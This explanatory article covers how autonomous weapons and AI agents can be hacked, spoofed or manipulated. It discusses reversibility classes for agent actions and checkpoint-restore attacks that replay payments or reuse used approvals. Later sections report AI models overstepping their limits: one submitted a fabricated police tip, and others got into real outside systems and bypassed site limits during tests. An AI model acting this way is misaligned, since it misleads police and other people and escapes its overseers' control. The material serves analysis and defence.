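# Irreversible harm from hacked, spoofed or manipulated autonomous systems, and their misuse by terrorists and authoritarian regimes

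## Autonomous systems and the ways an adversary can use them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, aircraft autopilots, delivery drones, self-driving cars, some missiles, and AI agents that send email or buy things on a user's behalf. This independence makes the systems useful, but it also makes them worth attacking, because an adversary who gains influence over one can do harm before its owner notices. Some harm, such as a death, is irreversible. The adversary may break into the system, feed it false data, or exploit its predictable behavior. A terrorist group or repressive government may not need any of these methods, since it can obtain its own system and use it as designed.

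Much of the vocabulary for these dangers comes from Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Who can stop the system, and when

Scharre sorts autonomous systems by what a person can still do once the system is running.

In semi-autonomous operation, a system completes a step and then waits for approval, as when a navigation app proposes a faster route and leaves the driver to accept it. Scharre's military example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. Nobody approves anything after launch, but the missile flies for only about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so if the crew has used it properly, it will strike the one radar they intended. It counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose that target and must make another decision before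 firing a second missile.

A supervised system acts unless a person halts it. One example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel, a brake and an attentive driver. Some armed forces also use supervised defences against large salvos of rockets and missiles. These defences fire by themselves while a crew watches, because a salvo could arrive faster than people can approve each shot.

A fully autonomous system acts where no person can stop it in time. One example is a thermostat in an empty house, because the householder only learns whether it worked after coming home. Another is the Harpy, a weapon that can circle over an area for more than two and a half hours, searching for a radar to dive into and destroy. Its crew knows roughly where enemy radars are likely to be, but not which one the Harpy will destroy, and may have no way to call it back.

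These labels describe a situation more than a product. With a phone app, the thermostat becomes a supervised system, but only while someone is looking at the app. An inattentive driver in the self-driving car, in dense traffic at highway speed, has what Scharre calls "merely the illusion of control". The labels also have little to do with sophistication. The thermostat is a very simple machine, yet in an empty house it is fully autonomous. A buyer who is promised "human supervision" therefore learns little unless the supplier also explains how much time the human has to intervene and what the human can see.

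### Hacking, spoofing and manipulation

Scharre argues that to keep control of an autonomous system, its operators must be able to predict what it will do where they use it, and to correct it when it does something else. In war, and in much of civilian life, adversaries try to stop them. Scharre names three ways of doing so, whose differences can be illustrated with a delivery drone that carries parcels across a city, navigates by satellite, and uses a camera to avoid obstacles.

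*Hacking* means taking control of or altering a system's software, hardware or communications without permission. For example, an adversary could break into the drone's flight software and take over the steering.

*Spoofing* means sending a system false data that it accepts as real. Here the adversary broadcasts counterfeit satellite-navigation signals without altering the drone's software. The drone, still following its owner's instructions, wrongly calculates that it has drifted off course, corrects its path, and sets the parcel down in the wrong yard.

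Scharre calls the remaining method "behavioral hacking". *Behavioural manipulation* is a better name because the adversary doesn't break into the system, but leaves it intact and exploits its predictable responses. Suppose the drone always lands when something blocks its path. A thief who learns this by watching a few deliveries flies a kite across the route. The drone correctly detects the kite and lands as its designers intended, but next to the thief.

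An investigator who recovered all three drones would find altered software in the hacked one. The spoofed drone's software would be unaltered, but its log would record positions where it had never been. The manipulated drone would have unaltered software and an accurate log, and would have lost its parcel by following a sensible rule. A defence against one attack can therefore be useless against another. For example, encrypting the link between the drone and its operator makes hacking harder but doesn't stop someone from using kites to manipulate the drone.

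Operators want an autonomous system to be predictable because that helps them control it. Yet Scharre points out that an adversary who can predict the system's behaviour can exploit it. Making a drone behave erratically would hinder the adversary, but its owner would no longer know what it will do either. No design avoids this problem entirely, though a system can be much more predictable to its owner than to a stranger.

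The borders between the three are somewhat blurred. Kerstin Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), includes a stop sign that an adversary has altered so that a car's vision software reads it as a speed-limit sign. The camera records the sign accurately, but the software misreads it. Still, it seems best to count this as spoofing, because the adversary falsified the input. Vignard also describes tampering with a system's training data, long before anyone switches the system on. That is closer to hacking, since the adversary has changed the system itself. A capable attacker will combine these methods.

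People can be deceived too, but Scharre argues that they have some built-in resistance. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for a crude enemy trick, and one who receives the coordinates of their own base will assume a mistake. An autonomous weapon cannot tell that such orders are absurd. Scharre had the machines of 2016 in mind, and the difference is smaller now because an AI agent built on a language model can sometimes recognise a suspicious instruction, though that is a weak safeguard where the harm is permanent.

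### When the system works as built

An adversary can also buy a drone of the same model and misuse it without tampering with its software or navigation signals. A terrorist group could put a bomb in the parcel bay, and the drone would deliver it to the address the group entered. An interior ministry could fly a hundred of them over a demonstration and run the footage through face-recognition software to learn who came. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the gap in capability between a drone that delivers packages and one that delivers explosives "need not be very great". They think the same is true of much other AI, because many tasks that people would benefit from automating can also serve harmful ends.

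In this fourth route, the owner is the adversary, so the usual security measures protect the wrong person. Measures that keep a system under its owner's control also keep it under a terrorist's control, and an encrypted link that shuts out thieves also shuts out the police. Limits on who can obtain the system, what any owner can make it do, or what a government may do with it might help, and they don't depend on the drone being technically secure.

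The route an adversary uses does not identify who the adversary is. Terrorists and governments can both hack autonomous systems, but with the fourth route they may not need to.

### From the 2015 letter to Zaporizhzhia

Misuse was the first of these risks to get wide public attention. In late July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). By the next day, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) by the institute's Max Tegmark. The letter covered weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make the targeting decisions for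 them. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", and cheap enough to end up with terrorists and dictators. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

Scharre's report followed in February 2016 and addressed a narrower question. Scharre set law and ethics aside, assumed that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully in at least some places, and asked how much worse things could go when such a weapon failed with nobody there to stop it. The report treated adversaries as one of several causes of failure, along with software bugs and bad weather. Scharre thought adversaries would have strong reasons to turn such weapons against their owners.

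Vignard's 2017 paper examined how an adversary could exploit autonomous weapons. Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons in one United Nations forum and cyber operations in another, with almost no experts in common, so there was a risk that neither would address weapons that could be hacked. Vignard held that armed forces could harden their systems but that "all systems have exploitable vulnerabilities", and imagined an enemy turning a weapon on civilians, critical infrastructure or the side that launched it. Commanders might then have to ground every weapon of that class while investigators determined whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack, so an enemy could put the whole class out of use with a single incident.

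In 2018, Brundage and 25 co-authors, including Scharre, considered both people who use AI to harm others and people who compromise AI systems that others rely on. They covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

These were mostly forecasts. In 2016 Scharre wrote, "Autonomous weapons generally do not exist". The word "generally" allowed for exceptions such as the Harpy, which the same report classes as a fully autonomous munition. Ten years later, the statement needs revising.

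On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe that its operators programmed it to fly to that gas station and that, once it was close, an onboard AI system chose the exact object to strike, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise (Andrew E. Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times, 2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

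The drones had no antennas, and the group of about six in which this one flew sent out no radio signals, so it is hard to see how a pilot could have steered it by radio. That alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no pilot either. The evidence for a choice comes from Ukrainian experts, who say that the drone's minicomputer, a Jetson Orin made by the American chip company Nvidia, held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs that the newspaper's reporters took of two other drones. The news site Meduza noted in its summary, *NYT* (2026), that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. The account of what the software did is detailed and consistent, but it comes from one side in a war, and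 nobody outside that side appears to have checked the code.

Even if the account is accurate, the strike was less open-ended than the flight of a Harpy, because a person selected the gas station and the machine selected a target within it. The drone was fully autonomous because it had no antenna, so no one could have called it off. On this account, the software did not select the three people who died. It was aiming at something else, and the drone hit a wall. But a supervisor who saw people in the way might have aborted the strike.

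There may have been a lethal case before Zaporizhzhia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, says his firm's drones killed Russian soldiers in a front-line trial in 2024, with no video feed and no link to an operator. In an interview quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed". That would be much closer to what the signatories of 2015 feared, because people would have chosen only the area. But the claim comes from the manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

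Outside war, the change has drawn less attention but affected far more people. AI agents now use real accounts and websites to read mail, fill in forms and place orders. Like military systems, they can run under different levels of human oversight. An agent can ask before each purchase, work while its user watches, or run overnight with nobody awake to stop it. Agents are also open to the same kinds of attack. A thief can steal an agent's login, send it a forged invoice, or plant instructions in a web page it will read. A fraudster can also run their own agent.

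Any organization considering an autonomous system, whether an army with a loitering weapon or an office with an agent that can pay bills, has to expect that others will try to copy it or turn it against its owner. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and came down largely intact. The computer that Ukrainian experts examined had no encryption, so an enemy could read its targeting code. The organization has to decide whether to field the system despite these risks, and under what limits.

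## Deciding which harms could not be undone

An organization considering such a system can begin by listing everything the system can do. The list should include unintended actions, because an adversary who takes control will not keep to the intended ones. The organization then has to work out whether anyone could undo the effects of each action, which is a separate question from how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. This distinguishes the harms it can repair later from those it has to prevent.

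### Sorting a system's actions

Database engineers have distinguished operations they can reverse from those they can only compensate for since at least the 1980s. In 2026 two groups adapted the idea to AI agents. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes:

- R0, no effect: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1, restorable: the agent can return everything to exactly how it was.
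- R2, compensable: a known further step leads to a state the owner accepts as good enough, at a limited cost that the owner can know beforehand.
- R3, hard to recover: putting things right takes another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort. Changes to access rights, passwords and physical objects belong here.
- R4, irreversible: disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, and anything else that nobody can recall or make good.

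An action with several effects takes the highest class among them, and an unclassified action counts as R4. An owner can then set how much permission the agent needs for each class.

R1 applies only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two. Disclosure is always R4 in this scheme, because people who have read a file still know what it said after it is restored from a backup.

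Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start by dividing an agent's state in two. The *epistemic state* is the information and beliefs in the agent's context, and the *world state* is whatever the agent has changed outside itself. An operator can always restore the epistemic state by cutting the context back to an earlier point, but can restore the world state only if the agent's actions allow it. Similarly, correcting the spoofed delivery drone's position estimate takes a moment, but doing so does not retrieve the parcel it left in the wrong yard.

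Their four classes describe an action's effect on the world state. An idempotent action (I) leaves it unchanged. A reversible action (R) has an exact inverse, as deleting a file is the inverse of creating it. A compensable action (K) has no inverse, but some follow-up leaves an acceptable result. For an irreversible action (X) no follow-up exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Applied to six actions, the two sets of definitions give roughly this:

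| Action | R0 to R4 | I, R, K, X | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a stored map | R0 | I | No outsider learns of the request |
| Deleting a backed-up file | R1 | R | The backup is complete, and the agent may restore it |
| Booking a ticket | R2 | K | The seller accepts cancellation for a known fee |
| Sending a payment | R3, or R2 with a guaranteed refund | X once settled | The bank or the recipient will return the money |
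| Publishing a secret | R4 | X | Nothing, once somebody has read it |
| Firing a weapon at a person | R4 | X | Nothing |

The schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent message as compensable, since the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to outsiders in R4. Either can be right, depending on what the email contains. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a list of informants. R4 is the safer default for an agent that an adversary might take over, because the adversary would choose the contents.

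Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, ρ, for a task. It is the number of available tools in classes I and R divided by the number of all available tools, so a task with eight tools, six of them in those classes, has a ratio of 0.75. The rationale is that a user may change the instructions halfway through a task. Actions in class I then need no undoing, and those in class R are usually easy to undo. A K action that conflicts with the new instructions carries a penalty that no planning can avoid, and after a conflicting X action the agent cannot fully meet the new instructions.

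One method undoes work only as far back as the first conflicting K or X action. In tests with simulated tools and 144 runs per method, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, against 11.41 for restarting. That is a good result for a user who has changed their mind. But an owner cleaning up after an attack may not know which steps the adversary influenced, so a full restart may be worth the lost work.

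The ratio is a poor guide to danger, because a system with nine harmless tools and one that fires a weapon scores 0.9. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs, but this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. When deciding whether to field a system, it's better to look at its K and X actions one by one.

The labels are also hard to get right. With AI help, Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 servers that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so by these labels more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, again with AI suggestions, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six lower.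 Sufi left only one of the 31 R1 tools in that class. Many of the differences depended on whether an outsider might see the change, or whether the agent could do the restoring itself. One reviewer who is also an author cannot settle which labels are correct, but the results give buyers most reason to doubt the label "restorable".

The hints that tool developers supply are no substitute for these labels. Among 481 tools that could be compared, the hints gave a different class from the draft labels for 118, and for 20 of those the agent would have acted without the approval that the draft label requires. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs that included attacks. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and a gate based on their classes would have stopped to ask before all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before the agent writes anything.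 The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read other data, because the request can disclose that data to an outsider.

### Why some harm is permanent

Death is the clearest irreversible harm, because compensating the family does nothing for the person who died. Injuries vary, since a broken arm usually heals and lost sight often does not return. Whether harm is reversible can also depend on who is nearby. The strike in Zaporizhzhia was probably aimed at propane tanks, which a gas station can replace, but it killed three people. Anyone classifying a weapon's actions as reversible or irreversible therefore has to consider what is around the target.

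Disclosure is permanent because other people now know the secret. The owner may still be able to limit the harm by making the secret worthless. A company that leaks a password can change it within minutes. A hospital that leaks a diagnosis has no such remedy, and neither does an army whose drone has broadcast its own troops' positions, at least until the troops can move.

Copies are a related problem, but a copy can do harm even if nobody has read it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep information from one session to the next. When a user asks such an agent to forget a fact, the fact may survive in raw logs, summaries, search indexes and memory shared with other agents. The survey cites a benchmark that tests whether a change reaches the entries that depend on it, and the tested memory systems scored 3%. The owner at least controls the machines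 that hold those copies. Nobody can be sure that a stranger told to delete a stolen file has done so. Whoever holds stolen software can keep using it, and a terrorist group can keep using a weapon design.

Destroyed evidence is a less obvious loss. If an attacker erases the only log of an attack, nobody can reconstruct it, because earlier backups contain no record of the attack. The owner then cannot tell whether an attack, a bug or an operator's mistake caused the incident, or whether other machines of the same model are safe to use. Vignard worries about a whole class of weapons being grounded during an investigation, and this problem is worse without the log because the investigation may never reach an answer. Families may also never learn who was responsible. Political power can also become hard to reverse if a ruler uses autonomous systems against everyone able to remove that ruler.

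Escalation between states differs from all of these because another government makes the decisive choice. Suppose false navigation signals lead an armed patrol boat across a border, where it fires on a foreign ship. The boat's owner can recall it, apologise and pay compensation, but the other government still has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe the attack was a mistake. The adversary who sent the signals may want it to conclude that the attack was deliberate.

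### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The bunker's computers reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Petrov judged the report false in less than five minutes. He was largely guessing, though he knew the system had flaws and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

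The evidence does not show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as popular versions of the story claim. Sources disagree about what he did. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, whereas Chatham House, a London think tank, says he reported them as a false alarm. He had no power to launch anything. Podvig (2025) explains in *False alarms and incidents* that control over Soviet nuclear weapons was centralized from the start. Chatham House judges that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, readying the chain of command for a launch order. Somebody would still have had to give that order, and some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have done so on a satellite warning alone.

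If a machine had replaced those people and launched missiles as soon as the satellites reported an attack, the Soviet missiles would have been in the air before anyone knew the report was false. The error would have become clear within the half hour or so that a missile takes to cross between the two countries, when no American warheads arrived. A bomber crew can turn back, but deployed nuclear missiles have no recall command, and adding one would give an enemy a signal to imitate. Even being able to destroy the missiles in flight would not have restored the earlier situation, because American sensors would have detected the launch and American leaders might already have retaliated. Petrov told the BBC he knew that nobody could have corrected his mistake if he had made one.

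The United States had false warnings of its own in 1979 and 1980, some from computer tests and some from worn-out chips. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* show that these warnings set off alert actions by bomber and missile forces. Commanders reversed those steps, but the other side can see such steps, and they can provoke it into a response that can't be undone. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of "extreme danger". All these alarms were accidents, but an adversary who could feed false data to a warning system might cause one on purpose, at a moment when the people receiving it were inclined to believe it.

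### When the undo fails

An action belongs in R1 only if its undo works, and an undo can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. Restoring it erased the second writer's work in all four variants they tried. Merging the two sets of changes instead removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to settle. The same loss occurred with databases. After the agent had created a table and someone else had added a row to it, deleting the table destroyed the row but returned the database to its exact earlier state, so checking that the earlier state was restored does not reveal the loss.

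Small differences in software can also determine whether an action can be undone. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe weak points, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use.

Many AI agent programs save checkpoints so that an agent can resume from an earlier state after a crash, but restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done in the world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 and crashes before the payment is recorded. Once restored, the agent sends the money again. Banks normally catch repeated payments by their reference number, but a language model writes the request anew and may generate a different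 number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. In the paper's experiment, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A dishonest payee able to make the agent crash could profit from this.

Used permissions can come back in the same way. Suppose a manager approves one deletion, the agent carries it out, and an employee then restores the agent to its state just before the deletion. The agent again holds the approval, with no memory of having used it, and the employee can have it delete a different customer's data. Both attempts of this kind succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was authentic, but a server that kept a list of used approvals blocked them. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults, such as tools running twice, in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools.

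In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to a common cause, which is that a restored agent can combine earlier and later states that never existed together. For example, an agent might remove malicious code from a project, scan the clean version and record that it passed. If a restore brings back the infected files but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the infected version as verified, even though nobody has forged anything. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, 1,735 runs in all, and restored each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint.

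| What goes wrong after the restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own state | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| Repeating the same steps gives a different result | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remains, but the agent has lost its record of it | 2.3% |

The researchers counted any mismatch that could change the outcome of the task, so most of these are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, not actual attacks. They picked 30 and built an attack on each, and all 30 attacks worked. The figure in the last row, which includes repeated payments, is low mainly because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

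An agent cannot avoid the problem just by changing when it records an action. Wu and colleagues tried recording before and after the action in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, with a failure between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically because it skipped an action that it had never carried out. Recording first is still usually safer for irreversible actions, since someone can send a missing payment later. Preventing both errors takes something outside the agent, such as a payment service that recognises a fixed reference number, or a permanent log of outside effects that no restore can erase. Zheng and colleagues propose such a log, with a second language model to compare each new request with the old ones, but they had not built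 it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, only 27 offered any form of rollback.

### Why permanence changes the decision

If a harm is permanent, there can be a reason to wait even when immediate use looks worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose value nobody yet knows. A society that waits can still develop the land next year, once it knows more, but it gives up that choice if it develops the land now. Keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value, and leaving it out of a calculation makes the irreversible course look better than it is too often.

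Suppose that using an autonomous system brings a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 5% chance that it has a flaw, which would show in the first year of use, do harm and end the use. The harm is permanent and costs 300. Starting now is worth

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (10 − 300) = 4.5.

Suppose that a year of testing would find the flaw if there is one. The organization gives up the first year's benefit and uses the system in the second year only if the test finds nothing, so testing first is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. An analyst who compared immediate use only with never using the system would approve immediate use, because 4.5 is more than zero, and would miss that testing first is better.

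If the organization could repair the same harm for 30, starting now would be worth 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (10 − 30) = 18, so there would be no reason to wait. In general, with a yearly benefit b, a probability p of the flaw and a harm H, starting now is worth b − pH more than testing first, because waiting gives up one year's benefit but avoids the expected harm. With these numbers, testing is better once the harm exceeds 200. Permanence matters because the option of repair limits H, which can otherwise be very large. But some permanent harms are too small to justify delaying a system for a year, such as an agent irreversibly publishing next week's lunch menu.

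Testing first is still better than starting now, as long as the test finds the flaw at least about two times in three.

Waiting loses this value if only real use reveals the flaw. After a year the organization would know no more than before, and the one remaining year of use would be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (10 − 300) = −5. Its best choice then would be never to start, which is worth 0, so starting at once, which is worth 4.5, is better. This objection to waiting is serious when a system has adversaries. An attacker who finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret until the system is guarding something valuable, so a year of testing without incident may show only that nobody has attacked yet.

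Delay can also do irreversible harm. If the system shoots down incoming rockets or brakes for pedestrians, people it could have saved may die during the test year, and the calculation should count their deaths as lost benefit. If the yearly benefit is 20 instead of 10, starting now is worth 24 and testing first is worth 19, even though the possible harm is still 300.

Often the organization can start small. For example, it could use the system at a tenth of full scale in the first year, with a tenth of the benefit and possible harm, and move to full scale if no flaw appears. This plan is worth 0.95 × (1 + 10) + 0.05 × (1 − 30) = 9, which is almost as good as a perfect test, and it works even if the flaw can be found only by using the system. It fails where a single error does all the harm, as with automated nuclear retaliation, or where an adversary waits to attack until the whole fleet is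 in service.

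## Estimating the damage before anyone can intervene

An organization that has listed the permanent harms its system could do still needs to know how many of them one failure could cause. Scharre calls this the system's *damage potential*, meaning the harm it could do if it fails, before a person can correct it or it stops by itself. Damage potential is separate from the chance of failure, so a system that almost never fails can still have a very high damage potential.

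Scharre starts from *inherent hazard*, which is how much harm the system can do by performing its task wrongly, given the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed track than among pedestrians, and a weapon that attacks only radars endangers civilians less than one that attacks people. The damage grows with how long the failure goes uncorrected and how fast the system acts in that time. A weapon's ammunition limits the damage, as a budget does for an AI agent that can spend money. A weapon that roams widely will also come across more wrong targets. The owner has to count all the identical systems in use at once, since a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

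Scharre compares four radar-hunting weapons that could share the same sensor and software, in which case they would all score the same in a laboratory test of the targeting software. He supposes that each begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM missile can do little harm, because the wrong object would have to lie in its small search area during its few minutes of flight. The Harpy has hours to find a wrong target but can destroy only one. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles. One needs a controller's approval before each shot, so the controller can stop it after the first mistake. The other needs no approval, might stay up for 8 to 24 hours, and could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

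### A rough estimate

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration and not taken from Scharre, combines most of these factors:

wrongful engagements = N × min(M, r × T)

N is the number of units, M the number of shots each carries, r the rate at which each fires, and T the time until somebody halts them. Each unit fires the smaller of M and r × T shots, because it can't fire more than it carries. Suppose 50 units carry four shots each and fire once every two minutes.

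| When the fleet stops | Shots per unit | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | 1 | 50 |
| After 8 minutes | 4 | 200 |
| After 20 minutes | 4 (out of ammunition) | 200 |
| After the first error, with approval needed for each shot | – | 1 |

The fleet runs out of ammunition after eight minutes, so a stop command that takes 20 minutes to arrive prevents no damage. With a halt that slow, loading two shots per unit instead of four would cut the damage to 100, but it wouldn't help if the halt came after two minutes. Halving the fleet would reduce the damage in both cases.

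The figure of 1 holds only if somebody recognises the first error and the order to halt reaches every unit in time. If 50 operators each approve one bad shot before that order reaches them, the total is 50 again.

These estimates are high because they assume that every unit fails at once, always has a wrong target within reach and never picks a right one. Accidents will rarely be that bad, though an adversary may try to create exactly those conditions. The formula also gives the number of engagements, not deaths, so the owner still has to multiply the result by the harm each engagement does.

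The same arithmetic works for AI agents. If an attacker tricks 20 agents into paying out $50 a minute each, starting just after the staff go home, the loss after eight hours is $480,000. A limit of $1,000 per agent would reduce the loss to $20,000, even if nobody noticed any sooner.

### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have prevented the shooting but failed, as it often had in exercises. The Patriot was in semi-autonomous mode, but the operator accepted its identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

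Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a Patriot's computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" to prepare for it, but the battery was in automatic mode, in which "ready" meant permission to fire, and it fired at once. For reasons investigators never established, its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

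Human approval did not prevent the first shooting, and a human action triggered the second. Scharre argues that only one aircraft was shot down in each incident because the crews saw that something was wrong and stopped firing. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

This counterfactual claim is stronger for the Tornado shooting than for the F/A-18 shooting. The conditions behind the Tornado shooting could have recurred, while Scharre concedes that those behind the F/A-18 shooting were so unusual that they probably would not have. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died. The lock-on doesn't prove that the battery would have fired, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to one aircraft.

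### How long it takes to notice

The loss of an aircraft is hard to miss. An AI agent's mistake can go unseen for months, which makes T very long.

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms.

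Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to tell the police, on 7 October. The police, who put the delay at two months, called it "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam, for reasons they did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators.

No adversary was involved, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The delay is still worrying, because even if a single task ends in minutes, the setup that produced one false tip can produce others until somebody notices. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Halting the whole fleet this way reduces the damage estimated by the formula, but the halt came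 almost three months after the tip.

Another of the company's cases took longer to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not discovered until August. Evidence can therefore sit in an organization's own files for seven months, and keeping logs shortens T only if a person or another program reads them in time.

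### When every copy fails together

A *shared flaw* is a weakness present in every copy of a system, so all copies can fail together. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. As they crossed the international date line, the onboard computers of all eight shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how the software would behave at the date line, even though everybody knew where the line was.

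Shared flaws hardly change the average number of failures, but they make the worst case much worse. Suppose each of 50 machines has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the owner can expect one failure every two years, and five or more in a year about once in 7,000 years. If one shared flaw causes all the failures instead, the average is still one every two years, but all 50 machines fail together once a century.

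People are more varied. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way, which protects an army against mass failure. That seems right for people who judge independently, but less so for people trained to rely on the same machine, and fifty such operators may be little better than one at catching its errors. An internal investigation after the Patriot shootings criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" across the Patriot community.

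In the clearest recent case of a fleet failing together, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of main roads across Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100, and the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts it at 100 or more. Some drivers could not brake in time and hit the stopped taxis. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the emergency button in the car brought no useful help. The police reported no injuries.

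凤凰网 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that made each car stop where it was. This is consistent with what one passenger reported, that customer service blamed the network. But Baidu had not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and the police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure".

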